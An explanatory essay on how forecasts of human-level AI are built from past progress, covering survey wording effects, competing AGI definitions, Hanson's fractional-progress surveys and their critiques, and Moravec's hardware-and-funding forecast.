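# Forecasting human-level AI from experience of past progress, when others control the funding

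## What is being dated and what such a forecast is made of

Human-level machine intelligence is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what humans can do intellectually. People have been predicting when it will arrive for more than half a century. AI researchers mostly name a year when surveyed, while futurists and professional forecasters publish an argument along with the year. Lately the most prominent forecasters have been the heads of AI laboratories, who give dates in interviews and conference talks. Many people in all these groups extrapolate from their experience of how the field has moved over ten or thirty years, what each generation of computers made possible, or how their own project is going.

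The oldest entry in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* is from 1970, when the statistician I. J. Good predicted 1993, give or take a decade, based partly on the cost and speed of electronic components and the number of neurons in the brain. The AI pioneer Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, allowed one to fifty years for a general theory of problem solving, then about another decade for a machine near human ability in fields such as mathematics and science. The mathematician and novelist Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, extrapolated the growth of computer hardware and wrote that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030. The philosopher Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used similar hardware arithmetic to argue for superhuman AI within the first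 third of the twenty-first century. These four forecasts are not all about the same kind of machine, since Vinge and Bostrom were dating machines that surpass people, and Solomonoff's machine is competent only in the fields its builders design it for.

### Target, rate and distance

Whatever the evidence, the forecaster needs a target, a rate of past progress toward it, and an estimate of the distance that remains. The calculation is then one line:

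*years left = remaining distance ÷ rate of progress*

A worked example makes the weak points easier to see. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI, the industry's usual name for human-level machine intelligence) as having the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems in percent across ten domains, including reasoning and memory, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives scores of 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and 57 percent for its GPT-5, from August 2025. That is a gain of 30 points in 29 months, or a little over 12 points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years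 from GPT-5's release, which puts human-level AI in early 2029.

That date rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the scale is right, meaning that a point near the top takes as long to gain as a point near the bottom, and that 100 percent matches what one means by human-level AI. Neither is obvious. Current systems have very uneven profiles on this test, with critical deficits in long-term memory. If the missing points are mostly in abilities that recent methods have barely improved, the average rate since 2023 is a poor guide to future progress on them, and at half that rate the date moves to the middle of 2032. On what 100 percent should cover, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* that nobody will ever have a complete set of the things people can do. Legg's practical remedy is to keep looking for tasks where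 the machine does worse than people, and to call it AGI once nobody can find one after a real effort.

The second assumption is that the inputs to progress will continue. Progress depends on money, computing power and researchers' hours, so "twelve points a year" means twelve points for whatever the laboratories put in during an average year of that period. Sarma and colleagues openly acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes investment will stay on roughly its present course. They list what could interrupt it, from tighter credit to a public backlash, but don't develop that scenario.

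Forty years earlier, Solomonoff had made spending an explicit term in his equations for what happens after machines reach human ability. In his model, money buys artificial computer scientists, and the larger the combined community of human and artificial ones, the faster the price of computing falls. Growth becomes infinite in a finite time, which Solomonoff took as a sign that the equations fail near that point. The time this takes depends on the budget. If a year's spending buys, at the initial price, as much capacity as the whole human computer science community, it takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5.

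In the model, a hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper. If progress were strictly proportional to spending, the same cut would lengthen the wait a hundredfold. A forecaster who wants to account for funding therefore has to estimate how strongly progress responds to it, and the one-line formula doesn't include that estimate.

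### How the wording moves the date

The date a forecast gives can depend heavily on how the target is defined. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median date, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, was 2047. A second group, asked the same about every *occupation*, gave a median date of 2116.

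The answers to the two questions lie 69 years apart, which is very odd. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that meets the first description ought to meet the second, or come close, and both questions asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey, so it is hardly a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They point out that only the task question came with an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". They also note that the occupation question came at the end of a series, after respondents had dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of such a job first may well lead people to give a later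 year.

Smaller changes to the question also matter. When Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for the year, the date with a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task was 17 years away. When they named the years and asked for probabilities, it was 34 years away. They also asked people how much of the way to human level their own area had come since they joined it, much as the economist Robin Hanson had done earlier. Extrapolating from those answers gave a median of 19 years. Most respondents probably had no settled date in mind and formed one from what the question gave them. Their answers still have some value, but anyone quoting 2047 should include the question that produced it.

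People do confuse capability with deployment. Even Sarma and colleagues, whose review is largely about such confusions, describe the 2116 figure as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told respondents to leave deployment out. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and Sarma and colleagues checked it.) The distinction is still useful. A capability can exist inside one company before it reaches ordinary products, and it can be in those products for years before its effect shows up in productivity figures. A computer scientist who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" may both be right.

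What would a usable wording look like? Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from a phrase common in earlier surveys, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and attached numbers to it. The machine should

- cover 95 percent of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists,
- match the median paid worker in each,
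- need no more than six months of training,
- and cost at most 10,000 times what the worker costs.

Each number can be changed to suit the forecast. For a forecast about the job market, Muehlhauser suggested 70 percent of occupations, a year of training and human wages. For one about losing control of AI, he would pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, require the machine to match a 90th-percentile worker, and set no limit on cost. These two events may be many years apart. Muehlhauser also noted that the phrase "human-level" tends to obscure how far ahead of people a machine will probably be in most occupations by the time it catches up with them in the last one on the list.

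The definitions of AGI in use in 2026 differ so much that executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed it is already here. Legg called that claim premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a much more demanding definition. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the version Hassabis gave at Davos in January, which requires all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the people who found new theories of physics or new genres of art, and an athlete's command of a body. The October version, in the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), keeps the full range of human cognition but leaves out the body. It also adds a test of whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would arrive at general relativity.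 The date given for AGI in this version is two to three years away.

Legg uses two thresholds. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers everything up to new scientific theories and symphonies. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and places full AGI three to six years later, in the early 2030s. Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded the same laboratory, differ by several years on when a similar level of AI will arrive. Headlines make them sound as if they agree because both seem to be talking about 2028 or so, but what Hassabis describes is much closer to Legg's full AGI.

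Forecasters who expect to be scored define their milestones more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets an occupational milestone that is met when a commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a narrower milestone, the "Automated Coder", which is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had a median of mid-2028 for that milestone.

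The institute's experts gave 2050 for the occupational milestone, about two decades later than Hassabis's date. Their bar is lower in most respects, since it does not require matching Einstein, so the difference in definitions cannot explain the later date. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that people with similar training, looking at the same data under the same definition, still come to very different conclusions. Agreeing on a definition removes disagreements that are only about wording, but forecasters can still disagree about how fast AI is progressing and how far it has to go.

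### Reading the date, and asking where it came from

It is easy to read too much into a median date. The researchers surveyed for the 2047 figure also gave machines a 10 percent chance of outdoing people at every task by 2027, so their forecast covers a wide span of years. The figure also combines many people's forecasts and may not match any one respondent's. Grace and colleagues took three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a curve to each set, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average crosses 50 percent.

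The institute's 2050 is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. The institute first asked its expert panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median answer was 80 percent. It then asked when this would happen, supposing that it does. The median answer was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore 80 percent times one half, or 40 percent. By the same rough arithmetic, which treats the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, the chance does not reach 50 percent until the later 2050s. Leaving out the condition therefore makes the 50 percent date most of a decade too early.

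Conditions of this sort are common. One is "without major negative disruption." Another, usually unspoken, is "if the laboratories go on spending," which matters most to a forecaster who does not control the budget. Such a forecaster can say what would probably happen if someone paid for the work, but whether someone will pay is a separate forecast about the funders.

The rate and the distance can come from an inside view or an outside view. In an inside view, the forecaster estimates them from the details of the project. Muehlhauser describes the typical argument, which is that human-level AI must be at least twenty years off because it needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and several other things that nobody is close to achieving. Hassabis reasoned similarly in February 2026. In Business Standard's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*, he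 says today's systems lack consistency, continual learning and long-term planning, and puts AGI five to eight years away. In an outside view, the forecaster sets the details aside and looks at how similar efforts turned out. For AI, that means checking whether earlier predictions erred in some regular way that forecasters should correct for, as Muehlhauser also tried to do.

The inside view uses far more of what an expert knows. Its weakness is the last step, turning the list of missing parts into a number of years. Muehlhauser admitted he had seen nobody do this with much more than gut feeling. In 2016, he felt with some confidence that there would be no human-level AI within ten years. Those ten years have now passed, and he was comfortably right by his own wording, which covers plumbers and nurses as well as programmers, but wrong by the standard of the executives who say AGI has arrived.

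## Turning progress seen over a career into a date

Muehlhauser objected to the inside view because nobody has a good way of turning a list of missing abilities into a number of years. The economist Robin Hanson avoided this problem by asking experts only about the past. In his fractional-progress method, someone who has watched a field for twenty years estimates how far it has come in that time, as a share of the whole distance to human ability, and the forecaster gets the date by division.

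*AI Progress Estimate* starts from Hanson's own experience. He was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, and in 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. The demonstration that impressed him most there was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its 2,247 sentences as true and 7.9 percent as describing something worth mentioning, which Hanson considered pretty good for such a hard problem. He guessed that the probability-related parts of AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. The few other veterans he asked at the conference roughly agreed.

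Until 2017, Hanson asked researchers he met at workshops and talks, about fifteen in all, how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities, and whether the pace had changed. He told them to define the subfield as people did twenty years earlier, which keeps approaches that went nowhere in the average. Someone defining it today would tend to include only the approaches that worked.

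If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in *T* years, then at a constant pace

*years left = T ÷ f − T*

Progress of five percent in twenty years implies 400 years in total, with 380 left. Ten percent implies 200 in total, with 180 left. The answers in the table come from AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* and Hanson's own notes, and the last column applies the formula starting from the year of each answer.

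| Field | Respondent, year | Covered in 20 years | Pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | steady | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | steady | 180 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | no answer | over 1,980 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | no answer | 80 |
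| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | already past human level | no answer | 0 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 380 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 180 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 180 |
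| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Human-understandable explanation | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | no answer | over 3,980 |

Hanson concluded from the early answers that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. A broadly capable AI would take longer, since it probably needs most of them.

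The division is very sensitive to small percentages. An estimate of 5 percent instead of 10 adds 200 years, and it is hard to believe that anyone's memory is precise enough to tell the two apart. The period chosen also affects whether progress seems to be slowing. Hanson saw steady progress over twenty years but said he would have called it a slowdown over thirty, because the longer period included Judea Pearl's 1988 book, a very large advance in probabilistic reasoning.

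The formula also requires steady progress, which Hanson argues for in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He says innovation consists mostly of many small gains, in locomotives as much as in academic research, where the most cited papers collect only a small part of all citations. A field that advances by thousands of small steps should reach its goal roughly when its average pace implies, perhaps 10 percent early or late. If one breakthrough could be enough, an expected wait of two centuries would mean a half-percent chance every year, including the next one. Hanson thinks AI is much closer to the first case.

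### Why one survey gave 372 years and another 36

In 2016, AI Impacts put the question to a larger group of machine-learning researchers and worded it more carefully. The survey defined three points for each respondent's area: where it stood when they started working in it, where it stood at the time of the survey, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level ability at the tasks the area studies. Respondents said what fraction of the distance from the first point to the third the area had covered. The formula is the same as for Hanson's survey, but with each person's years in the field instead of twenty.

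AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) compares the two surveys, measuring the time until HLAI from 2020 in both. It uses 107 of the 111 answers from 2016 and excludes people who said their area had already reached human level.

| Who answered | Number of people | Median years left, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
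| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The first figure comes from a simple calculation. An answer of 5 percent in 2012 leaves 380 years, and subtracting the eight that had passed by 2020 gives 372.

Two surveys asked nearly the same thing, but their results differed tenfold. Hanson pointed out that he had only asked people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts look at how the answers varied with experience. Restricting the 2016 sample in the same way raises its median from 36 years to 142. Veterans may give longer estimates because newcomers overrate the progress they happen to have seen, or because most of the progress is recent and veterans are averaging it with a long slow period.

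Recent acceleration alone can make two researchers' estimates of the time remaining differ threefold, even when they agree on the facts. Suppose a field covers 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI in fifteen years and another 15 percent in the next five. A twenty-year veteran correctly reports 20 percent in twenty years, and at that rate the rest would take 80 years. A colleague who arrived five years ago correctly reports that the field has since covered 15 of the 95 percentage points that remained, and at that rate the rest would take about 27 years.

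There is decent evidence that progress was accelerating. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it. Only nine of Hanson's respondents gave a view on the pace. Four saw acceleration, three saw none and two saw a slowdown. Nobody he asked in 2012 had noticed any acceleration. Kelley, Kautz and Legault, whom he asked in 2015 and 2016, all said it had happened within the previous two to five years, which is about when deep learning became the dominant method in speech and image recognition.

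The newcomers' answers are a better guide than the veterans' if the faster pace lasts, and a worse one if it is a passing boom. AI Impacts did not determine which it is.

Experience and acceleration still don't explain the whole gap between 142 and 372. With eight people on one side and about fifteen on the other, chance could easily produce a gap that size. The mix of fields also differed. The 2016 survey went only to machine-learning researchers, whereas Hanson's included people from analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. Hanson's respondents were also not a statistical sample. Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy describes them as people Hanson "happened to ask about AI progress". Hanson asked them in conversation, after publishing his own estimate, and Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, lists as one possible explanation that he somehow inspires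 agreement or modesty in the people he talks to.

Grace tried to explain why researchers who were asked directly for a date said thirty or forty years, while the answers of Hanson's respondents implied centuries. She suggested, among other explanations, that a direct question brings out the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take, and that a question about past progress avoids it. The 2016 survey counts against this. When asked directly for a date, its respondents gave a median of 40 years, or 36 years from 2020, which is exactly what their progress answers implied. The match was partly luck, because other ways of asking for a date gave less consistent results. Still, most of the gap disappeared when the same people answered both questions, which suggests that it came more from Hanson's choice of respondents than from his question.

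Hanson would still side with the veterans. He told AI Impacts that people asked about AI in general think abstractly and trust simple theories, much as they expect a happy marriage while being unsure about next week. A researcher who has worked on the same problems for twenty years is very aware of the ones that have seen no progress. This is a good reason to ask about particular fields, but it does less to justify extrapolating the answers in a straight line. Hanson himself said that such extrapolation has a limit, because past experience is no longer relevant if the problems, tools, people and incentives stop resembling those of the past.

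### What the straight line assumes about inputs

Scott Alexander argues in *Book Review* (2016), his Slate Star Codex review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, that even if AI had covered only 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human level in twenty years, one would expect the next twenty to go faster, with a bigger economy, better supporting technology and more money for research. Hanson answers in the book that extra research funding usually produces much less than proportionate progress. Alexander looked up the study cited for this and found that it was about government spending on agricultural research and crop productivity, which is thin support for a claim about AI. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), a post on Peter McCluskey's blog, notes that the book elsewhere cites a second study, of total research spending in thirty countries.

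If Hanson is right about diminishing returns, and each step takes a fixed multiple of the inputs the previous one took, a field needs exponentially growing inputs to advance at a steady pace. This fits what the early respondents described, since computing power grew enormously during their careers and they saw no acceleration. But it also means that 380 more years of progress at that pace would require 380 more years of exponential growth in inputs.

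Mark Xu and Carl Shulman calculated how much computing the 372-year extrapolation implies. They assumed that spending on the largest training run grows with the world economy, at 3.5 percent a year, and that a dollar buys ten times as much computing every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, spending would grow by a factor of about 10^5 and computing per dollar by about 10^48, so the largest training run would use about 10^53 times as much computing. The largest models of the time, such as GPT-3, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, so the extrapolation ends with a training run of about 10^76 operations. That is more than conventional computers could perform with all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Xu and Shulman reject the extrapolation because evolution produced human beings with vastly less computation.

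Shorter estimates imply less extreme amounts of computing. The 2016 veterans' estimate of 142 years corresponds to about 10^43 operations, which Xu and Shulman call more arguable but still extremely high. On the same assumptions, 36 years corresponds to only about 10^28. Xu and Shulman's worry about that figure is that the computing used in the largest models had been growing tenfold a year for several years, largely because laboratories were spending more, and nobody can keep that up for thirty years.

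Xu and Shulman use money to show where straight-line extrapolation goes wrong. A dollar growing at 10 percent a year becomes $1 billion after 217 years and $10 billion only 24 years later. An investor aiming for $10 billion who counts the first billion as 10 percent of the way and multiplies the elapsed time by ten will expect to wait 2,174 years, when the true total is about 241. If the investor counts in powers of ten instead, the dollar is 10 percent of the way when it reaches $10, which takes about 24 years, and multiplying that time by ten gives the right total.

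The date depends on which scale the experts had in mind. If their percentages behaved like the investor's dollars and doubled every five years, a field at 5 percent would reach 100 in about 22 years, not 380. But people ought to have noticed growth like that, since the second decade would bring four times the gain of the first, and the people Hanson asked in 2012 saw no acceleration. Grace's list includes a possible explanation. Someone who expects steady exponential growth may not call it acceleration, and so may use one scale for the question about distance and another for the question about pace. Nobody seems to have checked this by asking them.

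Xu and Shulman give another reason to expect the last stretch to go quickly. A chimpanzee has more than a tenth as much brain tissue as a human, and more than 99 percent of the time evolution took to produce humans had passed when chimpanzees appeared. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90 percent of the way to human level. If ratings of progress lag this far behind inputs, researchers will report small percentages until human-level AI is fairly close.

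A defender of Hanson can reply that computing power was never the bottleneck, and that even with unlimited hardware we still wouldn't know how to build a human-level machine. In that case the 10^53 merely accumulates while researchers look for ideas. Hanson similarly thought in 2019 that even with as much hardware as an insect has, we could not reproduce the many small, messy things insects do robustly. The roboticist Hans Moravec took nearly the opposite approach, dating machine intelligence by when computers would match the brain.

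This argument has some merit, since *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports two researchers' estimates that software accounts for about half of recent AI progress, which leaves a large role for ideas. But Hanson can't easily use it, because he also believes that better hardware is what lets researchers find better algorithms. His evidence is that gains from algorithms have kept surprisingly close to gains from hardware. Bayesian Investor gives his explanation less than a 50 percent chance of being right, since some third factor could be driving both. If Hanson is right, though, ideas depend on computing power, and Xu and Shulman's calculation applies to him after all.

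He may simply accept it. Hanson often measures progress in doublings of the economy and not in years, and in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog, he does so explicitly. He takes the rate of innovation to be roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and expects the economy to shrink once population starts to fall, perhaps thirty years from now. To find out how much innovation a shrinking economy still has in it, he asks how long a growing one would take to produce the same total output. If the growing economy doubles every *D* years and the shrinking one halves every *H* years, the answer is

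*D × log₂(1 + H ÷ D)*

With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, the period after the peak yields 43 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives about 73, or between 58 and 92 under other assumptions about fertility. After that, Hanson expects innovation to stay near zero, plausibly for many centuries. He thinks it will be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI before then. If the older estimate of two to four centuries is right, reaching it in time would be impossible, and the calendar date would depend mainly on when population recovers.

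The same dependence appears over much shorter periods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled human. It projects that systems will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029 if growth in computing slows as much as OpenAI's spending forecasts imply.

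### The estimates against AI in 2026

Hanson's survey is now old enough to check roughly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, went through the earliest answers in a comment on Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. AI has advanced a lot since then.

The estimates were most clearly wrong about language. Cardie's 20 percent, the most optimistic answer from a field still short of human level, implies human-level language processing in 2093. Kautz's 10 percent implies 2196. By 2022, Christiano already found it hard to write down a language task on which models did worse than people. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes models that produce new results in mathematics and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reading a specification and doing a day's work from it goes well beyond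 what Cardie's field was attempting in 1993.

The forecast for analogical reasoning did not fare much better. Mitchell's 5 percent implies the year 2392. A standard problem in that field is the letter-string puzzle, in which the solver sees how one string changes and has to change another in the same way. Christiano tried ten random puzzles on a 2022 model, and it got nine right. These puzzles are only a part of analogy, and Mitchell may have had more in mind. Still, they were central to the field as people conceived it in 1992, which is the definition Hanson asked for.

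Other fields are harder to judge. Christiano thought machines were close to or past human level at early vision, but Meese studies vision in humans, so the 5 percent may refer to how well scientists understand it. For computer-assisted training, Christiano had no good measure, though he suspected that the decade had brought far more than another 5 percent. On robotic grasping, he guessed that systems were roughly at human level in simulation and found it very hard to argue for less than 10 percent of further progress overall. Even that much progress would rule out Dollar's pace of under 1 percent in twenty years, but it wouldn't amount to human-level grasping in a real kitchen. Progress in Husfeldt's field, explanations that humans can understand, depends on what one counts. Models now explain things fluently, but that doesn't show whether their explanations match how they reached their answers.

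Knowledge representation shows a weakness in Hanson's rule about old definitions. In the 1990s, much of the field's work was writing down facts in a form that programs could use, and its best-known product was CYC, a huge hand-built collection of common-sense knowledge. Hanson once predicted that AIs able to use CYC would come well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Zack Davis, another commenter on Jotto999's post, points out that large language models have pretty clearly falsified this. Nobody finished the field's original programme, but language models made much of it unnecessary. A researcher who measured progress along the original route could honestly have reported 10 percent right up until that happened.

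Bayesian Investor noticed this problem in 2016. If a "subfield" is a guess about how to build intelligence, a few good guesses can make the median one obsolete, so averaging across subfields is a mistake. If it is a set of tasks that AI has to master, such as vision or language, the median is reasonable, and the slow subfields may matter even more. Hanson's list includes both kinds. Robotic grasping, for example, is a task that AI surely has to master to meet Muehlhauser's standard of 95 percent of all occupations, but a forecast limited to cognitive work can leave it out.

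The remaining distance is still hard to judge. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that solving one part of a problem tends to reveal further, unlisted parts. Chess once looked like a fair test of thinking, and when computers mastered it, people learned how much of thinking isn't like chess. A researcher who says today that AI has come 80 percent of the way may be leaving out abilities that nobody will notice are missing until AI has the listed ones. The large error in Hanson's survey went the other way, at least for language and analogy.

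Hanson has shortened his estimate, though not by much compared with how far those two fields have moved. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 was making the news, he gives a median of roughly 2150 and says he is pretty sure it won't happen within thirty years. According to *Robin Hanson AI x risk debate highlights and analysis*, he still said in a 2024 debate that it could take a hundred years. By then he was measuring the remaining distance differently, by the share of the world's pay that goes to AI rather than to human workers or other machines. That share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. Impressive demonstrations don't persuade him because one of them once misled him. In 1983, as a physics student, he read about the latest AI programs, decided that machines must be close to surpassing people at most thinking, and left for Silicon Valley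 to work on them.

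## Dating machine intelligence by the computers researchers can afford

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that computers powerful enough to match a person would be cheap by the 2020s. This was fourteen years before Hanson began his survey, and Moravec was arguing with AI veterans who thought human-level machines were a few centuries away. He based his prediction on robot vision, where he had seen what programs could do on each generation of computers. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

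| Speed | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable things, such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Get a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

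The last row is partly inference. Programs that could pick objects out of a cluttered bin already existed, but took about an hour at 10 MIPS. A 10,000-MIPS machine would do the same work in under four seconds. Above that speed Moravec had no data, because "research careers are too short, and computer memories too small".

### From the retina to the 2020s

To get from 10,000 MIPS to a human being, Moravec needed a way to convert nerve tissue into computing power. He chose the retina because its job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. A human retina reports edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each report, so

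*1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS*

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which makes it worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

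*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) prints readers' objections to the brain estimate, with Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg pointed out that, counted in neurons, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. That would lower the requirement to between 1 and 10 million MIPS (Sandberg wrote that it would raise the requirement, but the arithmetic gives a lower figure). Sandberg also made a second estimate, based on signals between groups of cells in the cortex, of 10 billion MIPS. Moravec continued to scale by volume, arguing that two small neurons can evolve as easily as one twice the size. He admitted that the retina might do either more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain.

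Moravec's forecast of the 2020s follows from the price trend in computing. After the Second World War computers doubled in capacity every two years, then every 18 months in the 1980s, and by the late 1990s apparently every year. In 1998 an AI program typically had about 500 MIPS, so 100 million MIPS was between 17 and 18 doublings away. Computers would reach that level in about 2016 if they doubled in capacity every year, 2024 if every 18 months, and 2033 if every two years. The forecast therefore didn't require the record pace of the 1990s to last.

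Because growth is exponential, errors about the brain also change the date fairly little. The estimates in the commentary differ by a factor of 10,000, but at 18 months per doubling, that shifts the date by only about 20 years.

### The twenty-million-dollar premise

Hardware alone would have given a much earlier date. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and ran at a few million MIPS. Moravec expected their successors to be more than powerful enough for human-level AI within a decade, so the hardware would have been ready by about 2008 if someone had set one of them aside for AI.

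He thought nobody would tie up a rare $20 million machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when millions of real humans were available and physicists had no cheaper substitute for the computer. In his view, machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, say about $1,000 for the brain, and AI research had to wait until then.

Between 12 and 20 years of Moravec's forecast come from a guess about how much people would be willing to pay. Moravec supported this guess with only a few sentences, though he spent pages on the brain's computing power. Changing the budget from $20 million to $1,000, a factor of 20,000, moves the date slightly more than the whole disagreement over the brain's computing power does.

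In the commentary, one reader, David Villa, argued that $20 million was worth spending just to prove that machine intelligence is possible, since governments spend far more to test theories in particle physics. He added that if a $20 million machine came close to human level, one costing $30 or $40 million might go beyond it and could help build cheaper ones. Moravec replied that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, because someone has to keep such a computer running, and that too few people expected it to pay off. He said that computing power increases exponentially with time, while money buys "merely linear increases". He was happy to work patiently towards AI around 2020 rather than pursue a crash project that might bring it a few years sooner.

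### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec also argued that the veterans who expected human-level AI to take centuries were judging by a period in which the most important input, the computing power used in AI research, had hardly grown. From 1960 to 1990 computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS, which he rated below the brainpower of an insect.

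The computing available to one program depends on three things:

*computing per program = total budget × computing per dollar ÷ number of programs*

Computing per dollar rose sharply, but the other two terms cancelled out the gain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives the prices of the machines that AI researchers used. In the mid-1960s, when defence funding was plentiful after Sputnik, they had $10 million supercomputers. Funding fell after the Vietnam War, and in the 1970s they used $1 million machines. The price fell to $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. As more researchers got their own computers, the field gained more machines with each generation of hardware, but hardly any faster ones.

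By 1990 a low-end personal computer with 1 MIPS cost $1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on, every improvement in hardware went into making their computers faster rather than cheaper. The computing power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 1,000 MIPS in 2000, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later caption to Moravec's chart. In the 1990s programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

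Chess was the main exception to the freeze. It brought so much publicity that IBM, Control Data, Cray and others lent their best machines or built special ones. Over forty years, chess programs went from atrocious play to beating the world champion, helped by a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could search. Moravec thought that oil exploration and intelligence work had also kept access to the largest computers, but that progress there was mostly secret.

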